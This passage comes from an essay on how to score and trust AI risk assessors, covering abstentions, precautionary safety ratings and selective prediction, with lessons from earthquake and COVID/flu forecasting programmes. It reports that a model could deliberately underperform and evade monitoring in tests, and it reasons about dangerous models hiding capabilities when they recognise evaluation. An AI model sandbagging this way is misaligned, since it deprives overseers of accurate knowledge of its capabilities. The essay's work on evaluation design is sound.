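When a failure costs 50, the developer should protect every model whatever the forecast, so abstaining does no harm. When it costs 10, the 5% forecasts are the useful ones, because they save the developer from protecting 120 fairly safe models. When it costs 4, only the higher forecasts justify protection, and abstaining from them discards all the assessor's useful information. In that row, even the uncorrected forecasts beat the base rate despite their negative skill score, because the decision depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 25%.

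The developer has to decide in advance what happens to a release if the assessor abstains. Otherwise, a developer who is keen to release a model can treat "no forecast" as clearance, while a critic can treat it as a warning. If everyone knows that the release will go ahead after an abstention, an assessor under pressure might abstain to avoid signing an unwelcome forecast.

A complete default has an action and a probability used for scoring. The two may seem to conflict. For example, a 14% base rate means the model will probably be fine, but a developer with a 2% threshold for acting should still protect it. If there is no usable base rate, the developer can at least set the action.

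### Ratings made because nobody could rule out a risk

Anthropic's safety policy already had a default of this kind in 2025. Anthropic said it had to apply stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. That May, it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against theft of the model and its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

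Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed those protections. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. According to the report, determining a model's status takes longer the closer the model is to a threshold. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level of protection, so it abstained only on whether Opus 4 needed Level 3.

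OpenAI has made similar decisions. In 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity to GPT‑5.3‑Codex, again because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 2026).

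A precautionary rating combines an abstention about the model's capability with a decision to add safeguards, so it should not be scored as a forecast that the model is High. If safeguards are warranted whenever the chance that a model is High exceeds 2%, a developer who sees a 10% chance should add them. About nine in ten of these ratings would be wrong if scored as forecasts, even though adding the safeguards was the right decision.

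But "could not rule out", like the Astra warning, gives no probability, and hardly anyone can rule out a 0.01% chance. Taken literally, the phrase would justify maximum safeguards for every model. A developer could instead write, "We apply High safeguards when the chance is above 10%, and we put it at 30% for this model." Anyone could then check whether about 30% of the models given that estimate later proved to be High.

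Uncertainty can also raise a rating without any firm new finding about the model. In 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations came to light. An assessor who loses confidence in an estimate should move it towards the default. This raises the rating only if the default is higher than the old estimate, so readers need to know the default.

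Precautions have drawbacks. Anthropic's ASL-3 report calls false positives, where a filter blocks a legitimate request, "inevitable", and its filters also use extra computing power. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and could stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complains that Fable 5 users are switched to an older model for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. These drawbacks can outweigh the benefit. Suppose protecting a model causes 1 unit of loss, a harm causes 50, and only one in 100 protected models would have caused the harm. Protecting all 100 models then causes 100 units of loss to prevent 50.

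A risk rating that never varies also stops being informative. In Murphy's terms, it has no resolution. By July 2026 OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology. Each rating may be justified, but a security team can't use them to decide which of the three models to worry about most.

Treating a precautionary rating as temporary and following it with better tests can limit both costs. Suppose a perfectly accurate test costs 0.5, with the other costs as before. Testing first and protecting only a dangerous model has an expected cost of 0.5 + p, compared with 1 for protecting at once and 50p for doing nothing. Testing therefore has the lowest expected cost when p is between about 1% and 50%, and a developer who "cannot rule out" a danger is likely to be roughly in that range. The developer can keep temporary protections on during the test, though their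 cost would narrow the range.

The Astra case came close to this. After its August 2026 warning, and with stricter security in place, OpenAI ran the model on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome. It also had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system. The model found and used two unknown flaws during the V8 test, and OpenAI settled the question within a month. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if they proved unnecessary, but its announcement set no date for deciding. A review date would stop a temporary rating from becoming permanent because nobody revisited it.

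### Scoring an assessor who can skip cases

Computer scientists call forecasting with an option to abstain *selective prediction*. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) contains the classic result. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention carries a penalty of t, the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being wrong is below t. An assessor with a low t skips many cases and makes few errors in the rest, so an error rate is hard to interpret without the coverage, which is the share of cases the assessor answered.

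In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) give each answer a confidence score, withhold every answer below a threshold, and compute the average loss on the rest. Repeating this for every threshold gives a *risk–coverage curve*, which plots average loss against coverage, the share of answers kept. They tested six language models on scientific claims and questions. The models differed only modestly in raw accuracy. Withholding low-confidence answers cut errors substantially at moderate coverage.

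The 200 models show how such a curve can mislead. The table starts with the 5% forecasts alone, then adds the 30% and finally the 80% forecasts.

| Forecasts issued | Coverage | Brier score on those cases | Skill on those cases | Skill on all 200, with 14% for skipped cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.0475 | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| 5% and 30% | 85% | 0.0835 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| 5%, 30% and 80% | 100% | 0.1310 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

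The assessor cuts its Brier score by almost two-thirds by skipping 40% of the cases. Most of that improvement comes from keeping the easy cases, since forecasting 14% for each of the 120 models it kept would score 0.0556. A risk–coverage curve should therefore also show the baseline's score on the same cases.

The last column is the best single summary. The scorer fills in the baseline's probability wherever the assessor abstained and computes skill over all the cases, so skipping a case adds nothing to the score. The Climate Prediction Center's shortcut is to multiply skill by coverage, which works there because a random guess is equally likely to be right in every grid square. With Brier scores, the scorer must instead multiply skill by the assessed cases' share of the baseline's total error. The 120 easy models make up 60% of the cases but only 28% of that error, so the result is 0.15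 × 0.28, or +0.04. Multiplying by coverage would give 0.15 × 0.60, or +0.09.

Filling in the baseline for abstentions also gives a calibrated assessor no reason to abstain. If the assessor's probability q is correct, stating it instead of the baseline b produces an expected gain of (q − b)², which is never negative. An assessor who abstains often under this rule must doubt their own calibration or want to avoid the effort.

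A guarantee about errors is easier to game. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) studies AI systems that label security alerts by type of attack or pass them to a human analyst. A common guarantee limits the share of all alerts that the system labels wrongly, say to 5%. A system that never labels anything satisfies it, and so does one that labels 5% of alerts and gets them all wrong. In one training run, Li saw a classifier meet its target without labelling any alerts, although this did not happen again when the classifier was retrained.

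Li proposes setting a minimum share of cases on which the system must act. If the system labels at least half of all alerts, and wrong labels make up at most 5% of all alerts, then it labels at least 45% of alerts correctly, and no more than one in ten of its labels is wrong. An assessor can also meet the target by using vaguer labels. One who merges "High" and "Critical" into "elevated" will make fewer errors without knowing any more, so the scorer also has to fix how specific the labels must be.

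In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) tested AI forecasters that could abstain. They replayed the news from January to March 2026 and asked AI agents 330 questions with no list of possible answers. A confident right answer scored 1, a confident wrong one scored −1, and a skipped question scored 0. GPT-5.5 did best, but the open-weight models scored below zero in their recommended setups, so they would have done better to skip every question.

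A negative score is a worse result than it may appear. If an agent gives a single answer a probability of p and that answer's true chance is q, the expected score is 2pq − p², which is negative only when p is more than twice q. One agent, Qwen3.6 Plus, made predictions on only 36.7% of the questions, while the others answered all of them. Goel and colleagues therefore also compared the agents on the questions that every agent had answered, and the ranking was the same. Any scorer comparing assessors with different coverage should also compare them on the questions they all answered.

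When answers are either right or wrong, a penalty for errors can make abstention worthwhile. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that leading AI benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, so a model facing four options gains 0.25 points on average by guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds λ ÷ (1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The penalty should therefore reflect how much worse an error is than an abstention. Ravikumar recommends reporting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, which lets readers apply their own penalty.

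None of these methods shows whether the assessor skipped the right cases. To find out, the scorer can ask for a sealed forecast on every case, including those where the assessor publicly abstains. If the sealed forecasts on the abstained cases beat the baseline, the assessor is abstaining too much.

### Grounds for abstaining

An assessor who can abstain for any reason can avoid every awkward case, so the acceptable reasons should be written down before forecasting begins. Four reasons seem defensible for AI risk.

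The clearest reason to abstain is a lack of comparable cases. An assessor can check for this by computing the base rate from several reasonable sets of past cases. Suppose the action threshold is 2%. If the sets give 5%, 10% and 20%, the assessor can't say much about the probability, but the developer should protect the model anyway because every rate is above the threshold. If they give 0.5% and 10%, the rates fall on both sides of the threshold, so the past cases don't settle the decision and the developer has to use the default action.

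An assessor should also be wary when a new case lies outside the range of past ones, for example when a model has tools that no earlier model had. The assessor may only need to abstain in part. *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) tested an AI detector of software flaws on code written later than the code used to set its alarm threshold. The detector still ranked flawed code above sound code fairly well (AUC 0.782), but at the old threshold it caught none of the flaws. An assessor in that position should withhold the probabilities and alarms but could still publish the ranking.

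A recent break in the baseline, such as the surge in CVEs in 2026, is a more awkward reason to abstain because it also undermines the default the assessor would fall back on. The 2025 rate was clearly out of date by then, much as "equal chances" was in a warming climate. The assessor should switch to a default based on recent cases or a trend, and say so before the next outcome is known. Two results in a row outside the baseline's 90% interval are a simple sign of such a break. If the results are independent and the interval is sound, a given pair will both fall outside it by chance only 1% of the time.

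The last reason to abstain is that a model may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, could underperform on purpose without detection. Suppose 10% of comparable models have a dangerous capability, and a test detects it 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the probability from 10% to 1.1%, which is below a 2% threshold. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and hide the capability, a clean result lowers the probability only to 5.8%, and the developer should still protect the model. If all of them do, the probability stays at 10%. An assessor who cannot estimate how often dangerous models hide the capability should not lower the forecast after a clean result, but should still give full weight to a test that detects the capability.

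## What record should earn trust

Earthquake scientists and epidemiologists run public programmes that score forecasts of dangerous events, using only forecasts made before the outcomes were known. Similar rules could apply to AI risk assessors.

### Earthquakes

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) began in California in 2007. It developed from a five-year experiment in which teams had to submit their forecasts for California before the test began on 1 January 2006. By 2018, CSEP had grown to four testing centres and more than 400 models and model versions (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018, *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*).

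Before each CSEP experiment, participants agree on the region, the range of magnitudes, the source of the earthquake data and the scoring methods. Teams whose forecasts change over time submit their code, and a testing centre runs it automatically. Nobody can adjust a forecast after an earthquake, and neither the modellers nor the testers may reinterpret the data. Schorlemmer and colleagues insist on testing against future earthquakes because a modeller who tests against past ones may have unknowingly built features of those earthquakes into the model.

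All the models in an earthquake forecasting experiment forecast the same quantities, so scientists can compare them with each other and with a simple reference, such as a model that assumes a constant earthquake rate. During major aftershock sequences, models of how earthquakes trigger one another have achieved probability gains of 100 to 1,000 over constant-rate models.

Surprisingly, the locations of past small earthquakes in California predicted moderate and strong ones over five to ten years better than many models that used geological faults or ground deformation. In Italy, some newer models of shaking intensity did no better than older ones of the same form, despite having more data. The tests affected practice. The developers of UCERF3, a major earthquake forecast for California, adopted a method of mapping small earthquakes that had done well in the tests, and Italy's forecasting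 system for its Civil Protection Agency combines models that CSEP has tested.

CSEP has the same difficulty with very large earthquakes that AI assessors have with catastrophes. Testing some theories about these earthquakes in a single region could take decades or centuries. Schorlemmer and colleagues propose pooling evidence from around the world and testing parts of a model separately.

### Epidemics

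The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a university laboratory launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Teams submitted weekly forecasts in a common format, and the Hub compared them with a naive baseline. The baseline's median was last week's count, and its spread came from past weekly changes.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 79 weeks of death forecasts using the weighted interval score, which is closely related to the quantile loss. Eighteen of 28 models beat the baseline. The most accurate was the Hub's ensemble, which combined the submitted forecasts and had 39% less error than the baseline.

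Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found that forecasts of new cases did worse, in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. They write in the abstract that most case forecasts beat the baseline, but their detailed results show that only a minority did so at state level. The CDC runs a yearly influenza forecasting challenge, FluSight, with a similar baseline. The influenza figures below come from Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, and from the CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*.

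| Forecasts | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, 2020–21 | 18 of 28 |
| COVID-19 cases by state, 2020–21 | 7 of 22 |
| Influenza admissions, 2021–22 | 6 of 23 |
| Influenza admissions, 2022–23 | 12 of 18 |
| Influenza admissions, 2023–24 | 19 of 28 |

All the counts except the last include the organisers' ensemble, and the totals of 28 for deaths, 23 and 18 also include the baseline. Many of these models came from specialist research groups, so expertise does not guarantee a better forecast than repeating last week's number.

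The CDC used the ensemble in its public communications but stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, after they had failed in several surges. In November 2020, fewer than half of the case counts for states and territories fell within the ensemble's 95% intervals, even one week ahead. The ensemble had still beaten the baseline on average, but it failed when cases were changing fastest, which is when people most needed a forecast. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* warns that hosting weak models on an official site can give them an "official imprimatur". A government that published an untested AI assessor's ratings would run the same risk.

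Combining forecasts has worked better than looking for the best forecaster. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) found that the CDC's ensemble ranked among the top forecasts in all ten seasons studied, while no type of model was consistently best. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles that gave more weight to models with good recent records. In each of three seasons, at least one weighted ensemble beat the plain median, but the best one kept changing. For AI risk, these results suggest using track records to decide which assessors to include, then taking the median of their forecasts.

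### An entry test for AI risk assessors

An assessor, whether a person, a team or an AI system, should meet seven conditions before anyone relaxes a precaution because of their forecasts.

1. A third party holds a dated copy of each forecast and its outcome rule. Otherwise the assessor could change either one later. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub accepted 230 of 3,555 submissions that teams had sent or updated more than a day late, after the teams attested that they were fixing coding errors. That was reasonable for research, but a test that affects the release of an AI model should score only what arrived by the deadline.
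2. Every registered forecast counts. An assessor who can drop failures can build a good record by guessing often.
3. Someone else chooses and runs the baseline, because a weak baseline improves a skill score just as much as a better forecast does.
4. The record contains at least 30 independent clusters of cases, or more if the sample-size calculation requires it. Thirty is a judgement, but with far fewer clusters a single unusual model release could decide the result.
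5. The lower end of the 95% interval for skill is above zero. An assessor who is only as good as the baseline then has about a 2.5% chance of passing.
6. The assessor reports coverage, and the scorer fills in the baseline for skipped cases. This stops an assessor from passing by answering only the easy questions.
7. Trust covers only the kind of event and the time horizon tested. The Hub's ensemble forecast COVID-19 deaths well and cases poorly, although both concerned the same disease. Even for deaths, 11 models beat the baseline one week ahead and 19 did so four weeks ahead.

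OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 meet the first two conditions. They fail the third because OpenAI ran the baselines itself, and the fourth because a single model release counts as one cluster. They also did not clearly beat the baseline of using the previous model's rates as the forecast.

An outside assessor could build a record faster than a developer can. An assessor covering ten developers that each release four models a year would have 40 clusters after one year, provided no surprise, such as a new attack technique, affected many of them at once.

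Passing the test shows only that an assessor beats the baseline on average. A developer who adds safeguards when the chance of harm exceeds 2% also needs to know whether harm occurs in about 1% of the cases where the assessor forecasts 1%. The record may contain too few harms to check this.

### When trust should lapse

A pass should last no more than a year, because AI models change so quickly, and some events should end it sooner.

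An assessor that substantially changes its method should have to earn trust again. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* describes an AI model that ranked tenth of 17 on relative score in its first FluSight season. After its developers changed the algorithm and refined the training data, it was among the top models in 2024–25. Its early record would have made the new version look worse than it was, and another change could just as easily make a good forecaster worse. The assessor can avoid a gap in trusted assessments by running the old and new versions side by side until the new one qualifies.

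Trust should also lapse when the old cases are no longer comparable to new ones. After the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, one-year forecasts for Japan became meaningless because the earthquakes it triggered dominated the record. Schorlemmer and colleagues recommend experiments that let models update after each event. An AI assessor could likewise reissue every open forecast after a major jump in capability, and the old forecasts would still count toward its record.

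An assessor who stops forecasting should have to qualify again. LNQ-ens1 was the best model of COVID-19 cases by most measures, but its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Its average score therefore doesn't cover the Delta and Omicron waves, when the other models struggled.

Poor results need more care, because skilled assessors also have bad spells. If each review has an 80% chance of confirming an assessor's skill, a skilled assessor will fail one review in five by chance. They would fail two in a row only 4% of the time if the reviews used separate cases, so it is reasonable to withdraw trust after two consecutive failures. Unreliable intervals can justify withdrawing it sooner. If an assessor's 95% intervals are sound, four or more of 20 independent forecasts will miss only 1.6% of the time.

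### How a record can mislead

The simplest way for an assessor to inflate a record is to choose easy questions. Cramer and colleagues usually left US territories out of their averages because many models correctly predicted few or no deaths there, which would have made any team that included them look better. Scoring the baseline on the same questions removes most of this advantage, but an assessor can then look for questions where the baseline is weak. Suppose a developer announces on Monday that its new model scored 80% on a test where the previous record was 60%. On Tuesday, an assessor needs no skill to beat a baseline that still uses 60%. Someone other than the assessor should therefore choose the questions, and the baseline should use everything publicly known on the day of the forecast.

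Back-tests are especially unreliable for AI forecasters, although they give immediate results. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if she had already died. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in a similar way.

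News reports mostly cover things that happened, so questions written from them afterwards are skewed towards those events. On yes-or-no questions from one such set, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. The AI system may also know about events after its developer's stated cutoff date. Paleka and colleagues got a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 to describe a meeting in November, though they note that it might have guessed the date from earlier reports. Back-tests are useful for choosing between methods, but they should not count towards the entry test.

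Changing the outcome rule can turn a miss into a hit. Sometimes a change is unavoidable, as when OpenAI replaced the risk levels that a 2025 survey had asked about. The scorer should apply the old rule where possible, void the forecast where it isn't, and publish the result both ways.

An assessor can also compute several scores, or run several versions of a method, and report only the best result. If ten independent versions are each only as good as the baseline, the chance that at least one passes is 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single version. Real versions resemble each other, so the chance would be lower, but still too high. The Forecast Hub made each team name one primary model in advance, and an AI assessor should likewise name a primary method and a primary score.

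The most serious problem arises when assessors control the outcome data. If a developer predicts 10 serious incidents and 20 occur, a monitoring system that misses half of them makes the forecast look perfect. Epidemiologists can sometimes check their outcome data against a second source. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* repeated its whole evaluation with another organisation's counts and got broadly the same results.

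An AI developer may hold the only data, so outside auditors need to check a sample, including cases the developer did not flag. A random sample won't work for rare failures. If a model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 replies, 10,000 random replies will contain about two examples. Auditors should therefore oversample suspicious replies and correct for the oversampling in their estimates.

### Objections to requiring a record

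Waiting for a record could be dangerous because the harm may come first, and a record for an unprecedented catastrophe will never exist in time. A developer that releases four major models a year would need more than seven years to supply 30 clusters, and by then the early models would be obsolete.

Other fields have also used risk estimates before they had a track record. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a catastrophic nuclear failure by combining the probabilities of the smaller failures that could lead to it. Jackson and colleagues caution that this approach assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for AI. The CDC began publishing COVID-19 case forecasts in August 2020, weeks after the COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting them, and withdrew them when they proved unreliable.

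A reasonable interim rule would let an unproven assessor raise precautions but not lower them. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards when the chance of harm exceeds 2%. The developer would add them if the default forecast is 1% and an unproven assessor says 5%, and would keep them if the default is 5% and the assessor says 1%. The rule also gives developers a reason to help assessors build records, since only a proven assessor can justify relaxing safeguards.

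The rule makes sense when a missed harm would be far worse than an unnecessary precaution. It works less well when caution is dangerous, for example when a delay keeps a useful security tool from defenders. The developer then has to compare the two dangers. An alarmist could abuse the rule, so each added precaution should have a review date, perhaps 90 days away, and each alarm should go on the assessor's record as a forecast with a probability.

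Another objection is that an assessment can be valuable without any measurable forecasting skill. A tester who finds a way around a model's safeguards has found a problem, even if they can't say how likely anyone is to exploit it. Writing out how an attack might unfold can reveal a missing safeguard that no base rate would have suggested. A forecasting test could also drive away people who are excellent at finding hazards but poor at estimating probabilities.

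All of this is a good reason to keep such assessments and to act on any hazard that others can confirm, but not to trust the probabilities the assessments give. Jackson and colleagues note that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it hard to use for setting thresholds or deciding which safeguards matter most. Until an assessor has a record, a developer can use the assessor's work to decide what to test and fix, but should not treat an assessment that found nothing as clearance. Hazard-finding can have a baseline too. If a standard checklist finds eight of the ten hazards that an expert review finds, the review contributes the other two, which may well be the most important.

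The last objection is that outsiders cannot score forecasts about private data. Some of this material should stay private, because conversations with an AI model contain personal information and a detailed account of a dangerous capability could help attackers.

Scoring doesn't require full publication, however, only the forecasts, the outcomes and the baseline's forecasts. A developer can publish a *cryptographic hash* of each forecast, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone edited the file. The file should include random text, because otherwise an outsider could try every likely probability until the fingerprint matched. The developer should also number the forecasts and eventually account for each, because hashes would not stop it from registering many contradictory forecasts and revealing only the correct one.

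An auditor with access to the data can then compute the score. Alternatively, the auditor can run the assessor's code inside the developer's systems, much as CSEP's testing centres run earthquake models. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation and tiered disclosure. For example, the public might see the skill score, its interval and the number of cases, a regulator might also see the forecasts, and only the auditor would see the underlying records. If a developer refuses even this limited disclosure, outsiders should treat its assessments as unproven and use them only to justify raising precautions, not lowering them.
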